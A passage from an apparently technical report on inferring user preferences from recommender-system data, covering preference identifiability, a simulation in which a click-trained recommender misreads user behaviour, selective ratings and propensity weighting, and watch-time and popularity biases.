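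Even when people choose sensibly, several sets of rewards can explain the same choices. In an extreme example from Rawat and Rust, the analyst sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. These rewards explain the observed behaviour perfectly but can give wrong predictions when circumstances change. Observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments solves this problem, provided the analyst already knows how the person turns goals into actions.

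*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that last assumption. It describes a person by a goal R and a decision procedure D, which contains all the person's rationality, biases and bad habits. Applying D to R gives π, the person's behaviour in every situation, so D(R) = π. The observer knows π completely, so further observation adds nothing. The first theorem states that for any behaviour and any goal, some decision procedure connects the two. This is true because one possible procedure produces that behaviour regardless of the goal.

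Take a viewer who watches a Spanish lesson when rested and celebrity gossip when tired. Each row below explains this behaviour perfectly.

| Account of the viewer | Rewards when rested (lesson, gossip) | Rewards when tired (lesson, gossip) | How the viewer chooses | What to show when tired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struggling learner | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | The better option when rested, the flashier one when tired | Lesson |
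| Perfect chooser | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Always the better option | Gossip |
| Creature of habit | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Lesson when rested, gossip when tired, whatever the goal | Either |
| Perfect bungler | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Always the worse option | Lesson |
| Reversed learner | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | The worse option when rested, the flashier one when tired | Gossip |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the perfect chooser, the creature of habit and the perfect bungler degenerate pairs. They fit the person's behaviour by construction, and we learn nothing useful about the person from them. Yet a recommender that treats every click as a wish is in effect using the perfect chooser as its model of the user.

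When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Behaviour can be computed from a goal and a decision procedure, so no account can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. The three degenerate accounts are barely longer than that, which puts them among the simplest available. For the perfect chooser, for example, the program needs only the behaviour, a rule that awards one point for matching it, and an instruction to collect the most points. The reversed learner differs from the struggling learner by little more than two minus signs, so choosing the simplest account cannot separate a goal from its opposite.

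These results hold for any programming language that can express such operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the true account of a person is much more complicated than the degenerate ones, because it must specify, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They argue for this at length but offer it as a conjecture. Their case against using simplicity to choose between accounts doesn't depend entirely on this conjecture, because even if the struggling learner were among the simplest accounts, its opposite would be equally simple.

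### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People constantly infer each other's wishes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is consistent with the theorem because people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone. A recommender needs such assumptions too, though perhaps only a few.

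Two assumptions are enough to single out one model of the viewer in the table. If rested people choose what they want more, the creature of habit, the perfect bungler and the reversed learner are ruled out. If tiredness does not change what people want, the perfect chooser is ruled out too, leaving only the struggling learner. But after a late shift, a viewer may really want an hour of gossip. The second assumption is then false, and the app will recommend Spanish verbs when the viewer wants gossip, even though the struggling learner model fits the log perfectly. Asking the viewer might reveal the mistake.

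A small error in an assumption can cause a large error in the platform's estimate of what users gain. Suppose a platform knows v and W for the moreish feed and sees sessions averaging fourteen videos, but believes that p is 0.75 when it is 0.8. It will conclude that users want eleven of the fourteen videos and gain 2.5 from a visit, when they actually want ten and gain 1.

Researchers disagree about how much this should worry anyone. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a tiny error in the assumed decision procedure can produce an enormous error in the inferred goal. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the proof has the person deviate from the assumed procedure at exactly the actions that the observer happened to record. Under a further condition they obtain a reassuring result:

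average squared error in the inferred goal ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

The constant c is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to the goal. Halving the error in the model of the person halves the largest possible error in the inferred goal. Roughly, the condition requires that as an option becomes more rewarding, the person never goes back to preferring its rival. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition. But in their experiments with simulated biases, and with people playing a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred goal.

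Skalse and Abate (2024) are less hopeful in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They analysed the three most common models of human choice in this field and found all of them highly sensitive to some mistakes, such as a wrong figure for how heavily people discount the future. They recommend checking inferred goals carefully and combining behaviour with other sources of data. Skalse and Abate look for guarantees that hold in the worst case, while Hong and colleagues describe conditions under which the worst case does not arise. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one goal fits the data best, so their result doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann. A better model of human error should usually help a recommender, but someone has to check the model's conclusions against evidence other than the behaviour that went into it.

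### What it costs users to steer

The users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model can only stay or leave. Real users can also skip a video in the hope of getting better ones later, and Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates when skipping is worthwhile. In this model, the user's deliberate self decides whether to accept a recommendation, and the impulsive self decides how long to stay with it. The algorithm aims to maximise engagement, although a benevolent platform that measured welfare by engagement would respond in the same way.

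In one of Shirali's examples, a woman wants calm music while she works. She is also a fan of a singer, X, whose songs hold her attention longer but distract her. A calm song is worth r(b) to her, and one of X's songs is worth a smaller amount, r(a). Other listeners love X, so the system plays X by default. If she always accepts, she gets r(a) every time. If she refuses once, she gets nothing for that turn, but the system learns what kind of listener she is and plays calm music from then on.

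Which is better depends on how much she cares about later songs. Let each song count for γ times as much as the one before it, with γ below 1. Accepting X for ever is worth r(a)/(1 − γ), and refusing once is worth γr(b)/(1 − γ), so refusing pays only if γ is greater than r(a)/r(b). Put another way, the number of songs she effectively looks ahead, 1/(1 − γ), has to exceed

r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

If a calm song is worth 1 to her and one of X's is worth 0.5, she needs to look only two songs ahead. If X's songs are worth 0.9, she needs to look ten ahead. A less patient listener keeps accepting X, and the system keeps playing X, so she loses a little each time. If enough listeners shared her tastes, calm music would be the default and she would have nothing to give up.

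Shirali then adds a button that the listener can press, with a little effort, to signal that she is not interested. She can now send this signal without giving up the whole song. Suppose that X's songs keep her listening twice as long as calm ones and that pressing the button reduces her payoff by 0.05. She can then press it and still accept X almost half the time. If she accepted X more often, the system would get more listening from X than from calm music and would not switch. Her average payoff from the turn in which she signals is now about 0.4, compared with zero for a plain refusal, and the required horizon falls from ten songs to six.

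Experiments that Shirali cites suggest that some people behave strategically towards recommenders. This is easier in the model than in real life, because the listener knows exactly what each kind of song is worth to her and the algorithm has a correct description of how each type of listener behaves. The model doesn't cover people who are unsure what they want, whom recommenders may misjudge most easily.

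### What models can and cannot establish

A proof that two feeds produce identical logs holds however much data a company has, so it can rule out a method before anyone spends money on it. But it doesn't show how often this happens on real platforms. Kleinberg and colleagues do not estimate p for any actual platform, and they leave the properties of real content to empirical research. Some of their conclusions also depend on simplifications. Their user accurately predicts how a visit will go, and so quits once p passes 5/6. Someone who underestimated the pull of the feed would keep coming back even though the visits left them worse off, and the platform would never get even the late warning of seeing them leave. The model also leaves out habit formation, which they acknowledge may play a major part in overuse.

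A good fit to the data does not show that a model is right, especially when a recommender has chosen the options. Economists usually test theories of choice by assuming that the menu a person sees is unrelated to that person's tastes. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) drops this assumption and proves that any record of choices is then consistent with people always picking what they like best.

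The data still narrow the possibilities. Suppose that an app shows half its users a choice between a lesson and gossip, and 90% of them pick gossip. If they picked what they preferred, at least 45% of all users prefer gossip and at least 5% prefer the lesson. The preferences of the other half remain unknown, because the app selected who saw the choice and those users may not be representative.

Showing the pair to a random sample would close most of that gap. It would also allow the choices to contradict the theory. If adding a third video to the menu led more people to choose the lesson, fixed preferences could not explain it. But if the recommender had picked each person's menu, the increase might only mean that different people had seen each menu.

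## A simulation in which the recommender fails and records success

In a simulation, researchers know exactly what the user wants because they programmed the user's tastes. They can let a recommender learn from the user's behaviour, then compare its records with what the user got. In *When proxy-driven learning is no better than random*, Zobel, Vázquez-Abad and Lin (2022) used simulations and proofs to study what they call representational incompleteness, where a system's categories or signals cannot express what the user cares about. In their most extreme example, the recommender records a perfect score while the user finds almost nothing to watch.

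### A rule that works when clicks mean liking

The simulated service recommends films to one person and has no data about anyone else. It sorts films into 100 categories, numbered 0 to 99, and in each round it shows a list of 20 films from 20 different categories. For each category it keeps an estimate of how much the user likes it:

estimate = times the user clicked on the category ÷ times the service showed it

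In most rounds the service shows the 20 categories with the highest estimates, which engineers call exploitation. In the other rounds it shows 20 categories at random, which they call exploration. A service that never explored might never show a category the user would love. The simulated service explores often at the start and gradually less often in later rounds.

Real services make the same trade-off. Hao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PinDCO*, report that Pinterest usually shows the version of an advertisement with the best predicted result but sometimes overrides that choice at random. The random share can be small, as in the live recommender described in *Online Matching* (2023), which used 1–2% of its traffic for exploration. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that new thumbnails became the winning choice about 72% of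 the time, whether the exploration rate started at 3% or at 10%. Su, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, warn that ordinary live trials often show exploration having no effect on engagement or even reducing it, because they don't capture what the service gains later.

Zobel and colleagues first tested the service on a user for whom its assumption about clicks is correct. This user clicks on a film exactly when they like it, and likes 75% of the films in half the categories and 50% in the other half. The best possible list contains 15 liked films on average, and a random list contains 12.5. After 1,000 rounds the service's average was 14.95.

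### The same rule with a different user

The researchers then changed only the user. The new user likes a single category, number 90, but doesn't know what it is called. They click on each film in the list in turn to see what it is, until they find one they like and watch it, or reach the end. A click now means only that the user is checking a film, but the service still counts it as a sign that they like the film.

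A smaller version, invented for this report, shows what goes wrong. There are six categories of film, each list contains two films, and the user likes only category 6. The service always displays a list in numerical order, and when categories are tied it picks the lowest-numbered ones. The recorded score is the number of clicks, and the true score is the number of films in the list that the user likes.

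| Round | How the service chooses | Categories shown | User clicks on | Recorded score | True score | Categories with a perfect record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At random | 3, 5 | Both | 2 | 0 | 3, 5 |
| 2 | Best estimates | 3, 5 | Both | 2 | 0 | 3, 5 |
| 3 | At random | 2, 6 | Both | 2 | 1 | 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| 4 | Best estimates | 2, 3 | Both | 2 | 0 | 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| 5 | At random | 1, 4 | Both | 2 | 0 | All six |
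| 6 | Best estimates | 1, 2 | Both | 2 | 0 | All six |

Round 3 is the only one that pleases the user, and its log entry looks like all the others. Category 6 has a perfect record, but so does every category the user clicks on while looking for it. Categories 1 to 5 always come before category 6 in a list, so the user always clicks on them and their records stay perfect. From round 6 onwards, the service shows categories 1 and 2 whenever it relies on its estimates.

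The same thing happens with 100 categories. Categories 0 to 89 always come before category 90, so they keep perfect records too. Once exploration has shown enough of them, they fill all 20 places. In the simulation, the recorded score rose towards 20 out of 20 while the true score fell towards zero, even though a random list would include category 90 one time in five. The result was the same when Zobel and colleagues replaced the learning rule with UCB, a common alternative that ranks little-tried categories higher than their records alone would.

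Exploration makes the outcome worse here. Without it, the service would keep repeating its first list, which has a one-in-five chance of including category 90. If the service explores, it eventually finds 20 lower-numbered categories to recommend instead of 90. As in the horror example, more data doesn't help a service that misreads it.

The outcome also depends on the arbitrary number assigned to the user's favourite category. When the favourite was category 5, the service kept showing it, and the true score rose to 1, the highest this user can get. The recorded score was 6, because the user clicked through categories 0 to 4 first. In the long run, users whose favourite is among the first 20 categories get it in nearly every list, and the other 80% almost never do. If every category is equally likely to be the favourite, the average true score is 0.2, the same as random lists would achieve.

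In a milder case, the user likes 88% of the films in category 3, 62% in category 26, 54% in category 45 and 92% in category 77. By the researchers' analysis, the service settles on categories 0 to 19, of which the user likes only category 3. The user therefore finds something to watch 88% of the time, compared with 99.8% if the list had included all four. The recorded score is 5.92, because the user always clicks on the first four films and, in the 12% of rounds when the film from category 3 disappoints, on the other 16 as well. That score is nearly seven times the average number of films the user likes per list, 0.88. The service still does better than a random recommender by this average, although Zobel and colleagues say that a random recommender would do better here too. A random list includes each category one time in five, so it would contain 0.2 × (0.88 + 0.62 + 0.54 + 0.92) ≈ 0.59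 liked films on average.

### A taste that the categories cannot express

In another simulation, the user clicks on exactly the films they like, which are those from Spain, Mexico and Colombia. But the service's categories don't capture this preference, because it sorts films under headings such as drama, comedy and Oscar winner and doesn't record their country. The user likes half of the films in every category.

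The service starts each category with 0.5 points, adds a point for every click, and shows categories in proportion to their points. Suppose that in the first round, by chance, drama gets three clicks and comedy gets none. Drama now has 3.5 points and comedy has 0.5, so the service is seven times as likely to pick drama for each place in the next list. But the user has now watched three of the dramas they would like. The service replaces them with new dramas, only half of which the user is likely to enjoy, so each viewing lowers drama's share of liked films by one percentage point on average. That share is now 47%, while comedy's is still 50%, so the service favours the category that has become slightly worse.

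Over many rounds, the service collected fewer clicks than one that chose categories at random. Both gradually ran out of films the user liked. The researchers then had the service replace every film it showed, clicked or not, and the supply of liked films held steady. The learning service still did worse than random choice, and a version using UCB did about as well as random choice. With a steady supply, about ten films in a random list of 20 suit the user, whereas a service that had each film's country could fill all 20 places with suitable films.

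This result depends on every category containing the same share of liked films, which leaves the service nothing to learn. If 70% of the dramas and 20% of the comedies came from the right countries, the service would learn from clicks to recommend more dramas, and it would beat chance without any record of the country. A company could also notice the failure easily by trying random lists for comparison. Because a click here means that the user likes the film, the random lists would get at least as many clicks as the company's own.

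### Whether the failure can be discovered

Zobel and colleagues conclude that such failures are "invisible to the system" and that no automatic method can discover them. The service's own score doesn't reveal the problem with category 90. Comparing clicks on its lists with clicks on random lists wouldn't reveal it either, because the user clicks on all 20 films in the failing lists and on about 19.7 films in an average random list.

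But the click log does contain the answer. About one random list in six includes both category 90 and at least one higher-numbered category. The user stops right after 90 in those lists and never stops early in any other list. A program that looked for such patterns would find this one, even with the lists in numerical order. If the favourite were category 99, however, it would always come last, and the user would click on every film in every list. Their log would be identical to that of someone who likes everything, so no analysis of the clicks could tell the two apart.

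Robotics researchers have built a general check of this kind. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who pushes a robot arm closer to a table, when none of the goals the robot can consider involves distance from the table. Their method estimates how well each goal explains the push. If all of them explain it badly, the robot can infer that its list is incomplete. A similar check could show that the film service is wrong to treat clicks on different films as independent, because all the films after category 90 lose their clicks at once. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a wrong model that still explains the person's behaviour fairly well. A favourite in category 99 is an extreme case, since the wrong model explains the clicks perfectly.

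Researchers who study web search have long used models in which people work down a list and stop. In *Cascading Bandits* (2015), the user clicks on the first attractive result, and the system treats everything below it as unseen rather than disliked. *DCM Bandits* (Katariya, Kveton and colleagues, 2016) allows several clicks before the user is satisfied, and its algorithm learns which results are attractive without ever observing satisfaction. But the algorithm counts every click as a sign of attraction, so it would not single out category 90. Crediting only the last click in each list would, since category 90 would be the only one to keep a perfect record. However, this shortcut did worse than the full algorithm in the paper's tests with simulated users who click on several results because all of them are attractive, so the best way to read clicks depends on the user.

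A system can learn part of this from data. Krause and Oosterhuis (2025), in *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options*, estimate what users prefer and how they choose at the same time. They simulated 500 users who made up to 500 choices each, in three ways. Their method predicted the choices well in all three cases, while standard models gave accurate probabilities only when they assumed the right way of choosing. But their method assumes that people pick whichever option seems best to them, apart from random errors that all follow the same pattern, so it doesn't fit someone who clicks down a list in order.

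### What would expose the error

The true score collapses only because the lists have a fixed order. Zobel and colleagues concede that if the service shuffled them, it would eventually find category 90, the one the user likes. Other categories would sometimes come after 90, go unclicked and lose their perfect records. By a rough calculation, only about 19 other categories would still have perfect records after about 85 random lists, so every list would have room for category 90. Shuffling is a simple form of randomised exposure, which also helps with real logs. But it wouldn't correct the recorded score. The user would click on 10.5 films on average to find the one they like, so the service would still overstate its success about tenfold even when it showed the right category.

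Breaking ties by category number also matters. If the service kept the numerical order on screen but chose at random among tied categories, it would fill the 20 places from 91 categories. Category 90 would then appear in about 22% of lists, slightly more often than in random lists.

The simulated service also ignores what happens after a click. The user opens as many as 20 films and watches at most one, which any real streaming service would notice. If the simulated service counted only films that the user went on to watch, category 90 would score perfectly and every other category would score zero. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) describes a check of this kind on a news site. When the site began to personalise its article rankings, the click rate rose by about 14%. The rate at which readers abandoned an article after clicking stayed the same, so clickbait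 was unlikely to explain the increase.

Ma (2026), in *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User*, reaches a similar conclusion about how far people look down a list. Someone may stop because they have found what they wanted or because they have given up, and a purchase or a long read can separate the two, but more records of where people stop cannot. Ma also shows that a better model of the user can get more out of the same log. When applied to records from the Chinese search engine Baidu, a model of when people stop produced rankings that agreed with expert judgments more closely than those of models trained on clicks. Viewing would be enough to expose the error in the simulation, though it can mislead in other cases, as it did with the father who watched eating contests because he was too tired to stop.

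Data from other users would help in both of the researchers' examples. If most people click only on what they like, someone who clicks on every film in list after list stands out. But pooling clicks would repeat the mistake if everyone clicked down the list in the same way. In the example of the hidden taste, a service that learns from what similar users watched doesn't need a label for the country if enough people share the taste.

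The most direct addition is to ask the user a question, such as whether they found something to watch. The service would expect the user who likes only category 90 to say yes nearly every time, but that user would almost always say no. A real user might also cancel after a few such evenings, while the simulated one returns for every round.

With these additions, a service could detect both simulated failures. Zobel and colleagues accept that developers can fix a limitation once they know about it, and their claim concerns limitations that nobody has thought of. That claim holds for a service that judges its success by the same signal it learns from, because the service then has no evidence that it is misreading the signal. Each addition helps with only some errors and requires its own assumption, such as that people watch the films they like or answer questions truthfully. Armstrong and Mindermann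 show that if a system makes no assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to their goals, then whatever it does, some goal that fits a person's behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss. The simulations don't show how often real services fail in these ways, because the researchers chose how the users behaved.

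## Studies of logged data: sparse and selective records

The simulated film service had a complete record of the films it had shown. A real log often contains only what people did, and it has no entry for most pairs of person and item. If someone has never clicked on a particular documentary, they may dislike documentaries, they may have scrolled past it without noticing, or the service may never have shown it to them.

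### What an empty cell means

*Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) describes a recommender for a television service that had no ratings to learn from. The data were viewing records from about 300,000 set-top boxes over four weeks, in which about 17,000 programmes aired. In a table with a row for each box and a column for each programme, more than 99% of the cells were empty. A model that ignored the empty cells would learn only from positive evidence, but one that treated them as dislikes would count programmes that viewers had never heard of as disliked.

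Hu and colleagues gave each cell two numbers. The preference p is 1 if the box played any of the programme and 0 otherwise. The confidence c says how much weight that preference deserves:

c = 1 + αr

Here r is the number of times the box played the programme, with 70% of one showing counted as 0.7, and α is a constant set to 40. A programme that nobody watched gets a preference p of 0 with a confidence c of 1, and a programme watched once to the end gets a preference of 1 with a confidence of 41. Training then chooses predictions p̂ that make the sum of c(p − p̂)² small. An error of the same size therefore adds 41 times as much to the sum for the watched programme as for the unwatched one.

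The filled cells could also mislead, because people leave the television on without watching it. Hu and colleagues therefore gave the third programme in a row on the same channel half its usual weight, and the fifth almost none. They also put r on a logarithmic scale, because a video recorder could log the same programme hundreds of times.

To test the model, they ranked all the programmes for each box and checked where the programmes watched the following week came in the list, leaving out any the box had already played. A random order would put these programmes 50% of the way down on average.

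| How the recommender read the log | Average position of programmes watched the next week |
|---|---|
| Same list for everyone, most popular first | 16.5% |
| Amount of viewing as strength of preference | 13.4% |
| Watched or not, all cells equally reliable | 10.5% |
| Watched or not, with confidence | 8.6% |

Separating preference from confidence clearly helped, but an unwatched programme still enters the model as a weak "no", whether the viewer would love it or hate it. Hu and colleagues suggested varying the confidence assigned to unwatched programmes, for instance when one had been on at the same time as a favourite. They also pointed out that a recommender should lead people to things they would otherwise have missed, which a test on next week's viewing doesn't measure.

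Modern video feeds log every video they show, so their logs distinguish videos a viewer skipped from videos the viewer was never shown. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes the ambiguity that remains on YouTube Shorts, Google's short-video service. A viewer who swipes away quickly may dislike the video, may already have got what they wanted from it, or may be looking for something else. The paper's model treats missing answers to surveys, and other missing feedback of kinds that viewers rarely give, as unknown rather than negative.

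### Ratings that people choose to give

Ratings avoid some of this ambiguity, but people choose what to rate. Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance of recording a value depends on the value itself. If people mostly rate songs they love, the missing ratings will be lower than the recorded ones, so the average of the recorded ratings will be too high.

Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, measured this effect with listeners to Yahoo's LaunchCast, an online radio service. They picked 1,000 songs at random from those with at least 500 ratings. In August and September 2006, they asked each participant to rate ten of these songs, also picked at random. Participants could play a thirty-second clip before answering. The main analysis covers 5,400 people who had already rated at least ten songs in the ordinary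 way, so the researchers could compare the ratings people had chosen to give with their ratings of randomly selected songs.

The ordinary ratings contained many times more fours and fives than the ratings of randomly chosen songs. Participants did not seem to judge more harshly in the study. In about 1,700 cases the same person had rated the same song in both sets, and the two ratings agreed well.

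About 65% of participants said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. The table compares their reported habits with the researchers' estimate of the chance that the ordinary record contained a rating. It matches the five opinions to ratings of one to five stars.

| Opinion of the song | Say they rate such songs "very often" | Estimated chance that the record contains the rating |
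|---|---|---|
| Hate (one star) | 78% | 1.4% |
| Don't like | 64% | 1.1% |
| Neutral | 37% | 2.7% |
| Like | 73% | 6.3% |
| Love (five stars) | 94% | 22.5% |

Most people said they were quick to rate songs they hated, yet five-star ratings were sixteen times as likely to be recorded as one-star ratings. The most likely explanation is that listeners rarely heard songs they hated, because their ratings influenced what the station played. If so, much of the selection happens before listeners decide whether to rate a song.

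Marlin and colleagues next took a model that sorts listeners into groups with similar tastes, trained it on the ordinary ratings and tested it on the random ones. When the model did not account for how the ratings had come to be recorded, its predictions were wrong by 1.21 stars on average, and it did best with a single group, which means no personalisation. Adding groups improved its fit to the ordinary ratings but made its predictions for random songs slightly worse. When the researchers supplied the chances in the table's last column, the average error fell to 0.71 stars, and the model did best with ten groups.

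The researchers had estimated those chances from 400 participants kept out of the test, so about 4,000 random ratings were enough to improve predictions for thousands of other people. The ordinary record could not replace those random ratings. When the researchers let the model adjust the chances itself, it tended to predict a two for almost every missing rating, and its error stayed well above 0.71. *Matrix Completion under Low-Rank Missing Mechanism* (2018) calculates that 97.6% of the possible ratings in the public version of the data are missing. The share ranges from 35% to 99% for individual users.

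### Weighting each rating by its rarity

If a service knows how likely each rating was to be recorded, it can correct for the selection. Suppose a listener would like 200 of the 1,000 songs in a catalogue, and rates a song with probability 0.10 if they like it and 0.01 if they dislike it.

| | Songs | Chance of a rating | Expected ratings | Weight of each rating | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
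| Liked | 200 | 0.10 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Disliked | 800 | 0.01 | 8 | 100 | 800 |

The record contains 20 likes and 8 dislikes, so the listener appears to like 71% of songs. But a disliked song has a one in a hundred chance of being rated, so each recorded dislike represents about a hundred disliked songs. Weighting each rating by the inverse of the probability that the song would be rated gives 200 liked songs out of 1,000, which is the correct 20%.

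Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, brought this method, inverse-probability weighting, from medical and survey statistics to recommenders. To estimate a model's average error over all N pairs of a user and an item, they compute

estimated error = (1/N) × sum over recorded ratings of (error ÷ probability of recording)

A pair with probability P of appearing in the record counts 1/P times when it appears, so every pair counts once on average.

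Schnabel and colleagues checked the formula on a complete table of ratings, which they made by using a model to fill in the missing entries of a public set of 100,000 film ratings. They treated this table as the truth and hid about 95% of it, with low ratings the most likely to be hidden. They then compared two sets of predictions, each correct except for an equal number of films that it wrongly gave five stars.

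| Mistake in the predictions | True average error | Error on the visible ratings | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five stars for films that deserve one | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Five stars for films that deserve four | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The models rank in the opposite order when they are tested only on the visible ratings. A service that relied on this test would choose the model that recommends films people hate, because hardly anyone who hates those films has rated them.

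Weighting also improved predictions for real users. On the Yahoo data, it cut the average squared error for random songs from 1.89 to 0.99. In a second test, 290 people browsed an online shop for the coat they most wanted to buy, then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. Weighting reduced the error less in this test, from 1.20 to 1.09. The Yahoo weights drew on a small sample of the ratings of random songs, while the coat weights relied on characteristics of the shoppers and coats. This may explain some of the difference, but the datasets differ in other ways too.

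### When the weights fail

When ratings are rare, the estimate is sensitive to chance. The listener in the example could easily rate five or eleven disliked songs instead of eight, and dividing the weighted likes by the weighted total would then give an estimate of 29% or 15%. If the service wrongly set the chance of a rating for disliked songs at 0.02, it would estimate that the listener likes 33% of songs, which is still much closer to the truth than 71%. Similarly, in tests by Schnabel and colleagues, even poorly estimated weights did no worse than no weights. But *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) still describes setting the probabilities as a major challenge.

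Weighting cannot help when an item has zero probability of being shown. Suppose the catalogue also contains 100 jazz songs that the station never plays to this listener. There are no jazz ratings to weight, so the share of songs the listener would like could be anything from 18% to 27%. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, warn medical researchers that if some patients could never have received a treatment, the data may not determine its average effect. A recommender that always shows only its top-ranked items has the same problem, because every other item has zero probability of being shown.

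Weights can also fail when something the service doesn't observe, such as a user's salary (Li 2026, *PUID*), affects both what enters the record and what people think of it. In the example of the 1,000 songs, suppose the service doesn't account for the effect of liking a song on whether the listener rates it. With 28 ratings for 1,000 songs, it gives every song a 0.028 probability of being rated. That probability is accurate as an average over all songs, but the weighted record shows 714 liked songs and 286 disliked ones, so the share of liked songs is still 71%, the same as without weights. Li's method replaces each probability with a range, which is wider where the service seems to be missing more information.

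More is hidden when users do the selecting than when the system does. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) observes that past recommendations always depend on information the system had. A company could therefore record the probability of each recommendation as it makes it, but it can't record its users' reasons for accepting one.

Schmit and Riquelme (2018), in *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems*, show how such private reasons distort average ratings. Suppose an ordinary diner gives restaurant A 3.2 stars and restaurant B 3.0, and a diner whom a restaurant suits gives it one star more. Each restaurant suits half of all diners, independently, and diners know in advance which ones suit them. They go to A, which the app recommends, unless only B suits them. A then suits two-thirds of its customers and averages 3.87 stars, while B suits all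 of its customers and averages 4.0, so B is rated higher even though it is the worse restaurant. Schmit and Riquelme prove that, in a model of this kind, a service that relies on average ratings keeps misleading a fixed share of users however much data it collects. They propose, among other things, asking diners how the meal compared with what they expected. B's customers expected to enjoy it, so the effect of their private reasons on the ratings would largely cancel out.

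Newer comparisons also suggest that the gains from weighting depend on the measure. *ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model ranked an item the user liked above one they did not, using random items. Weighting raised the figure from 66.5% to 67.4% for coats, left it at about 64.5% for Yahoo songs, and lowered it from 56.2% to 54.2% for videos from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service. The earlier Yahoo result may differ because weighting mainly corrects predictions that are too high for all songs, which reduces the error in stars but needn't change how the songs are ranked.

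### Long videos collect more watch time

Even a complete record of what a service has shown can mislead. Suppose a viewer watches all of a 15-second video and gives up on a two-minute video after 40 seconds. The abandoned video has the longer watch time. Measuring the share watched instead puts the short video ahead, 100% to 33%, but that measure favours short videos in general because they are easier to finish.

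*Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) followed the effect on Kuaishou, which was trying to increase watch time. Over eleven months, the platform shifted steadily towards showing longer videos. To correct for the effect, the researchers estimated watch time within groups of videos of similar length. Using more groups improved the predictions until each group contained too few observations.

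Chang and colleagues take a more general approach for YouTube Shorts. For each reaction, such as finishing a video or liking it, their model adds two terms:

predicted reaction = baseline + advantage

The baseline uses only the video's length, the viewer's general habits and the circumstances of the session. The researchers train it separately, so the advantage tends to capture only what the baseline can't explain. If similar viewers usually watch 60 seconds of a two-minute video, 40 seconds is a mildly bad sign, even though it is longer than an entire 15-second video.

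The model also separates how much people watch, how readily they respond and whether the response is positive. Two viewers who finish a video have the same watch time even if one taps "like" and the other "dislike". The final ranking ignores how readily people respond, because a tendency to react is not evidence of liking. In live trials, the new model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%, which is better evidence than a more accurate forecast of watch time would be. The adjustment could still undervalue long videos for someone who really prefers them.

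### Popular items and niche tastes

Popular items generate more data, so a recommender learns more about them. Hu and colleagues' television model was much less accurate for little-watched programmes than for popular ones. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) adapts inverse-probability weighting to this problem, giving recorded interactions different weights to offset the extra exposure that popular items receive. But some items are popular because people like them, and a crude weight would penalise those too.

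It is common to assume that recommenders push everyone towards hits. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, checked this for individual users, in a project by researchers mostly at Amazon Music. They compare the popularity of a person's recommendations with the popularity of what that person chose before. Comparing averages is not enough. If half of someone's songs have 10 plays each and half have 1,000, a list of songs with about 500 plays has nearly the right average and matches none of their listening. The researchers therefore compare the whole spread:

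mismatch = average of (τ − τ̂)²

Each share τ, such as 30%, has a popularity cutoff that 30% of the recommendations fall below, and τ̂ is the share of the person's history that falls below the same cutoff. In the example, τ̂ is always 50% because half the history is less popular than any of the recommendations. With τ at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the mismatch is 0.08, where zero would be a perfect match.

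Schirmer and colleagues applied this to a standard recommender on four public datasets. For check-ins at places in Tokyo, the recommendations matched people's histories well. For two sets of film ratings and one of beer ratings, the recommendations were slightly less popular overall than people's past choices. Their popularity also varied too little, so the most obscure recommendations were, if anything, not obscure enough. A recommender can therefore underserve niche tastes even when its average recommendation is not too popular.

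Steering all users uniformly away from popular items often increased the mismatch, and more than doubled it for the Tokyo check-ins and the smaller set of film ratings. Steering each user according to an estimate of their own mismatch reduced it by 4% to 16% on the four datasets. But this method measures mismatch against a person's history, which earlier recommendations may have shaped.

### Several people on one account

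Hu and colleagues expected their predictions to be more accurate for set-top boxes with more viewing, as in earlier work with ratings. Except for boxes with almost no history, accuracy was about the same for light and heavy viewing. They suggested that the busiest boxes served whole households, so the extra data described several people rather than one person in more detail, but they did not test this.

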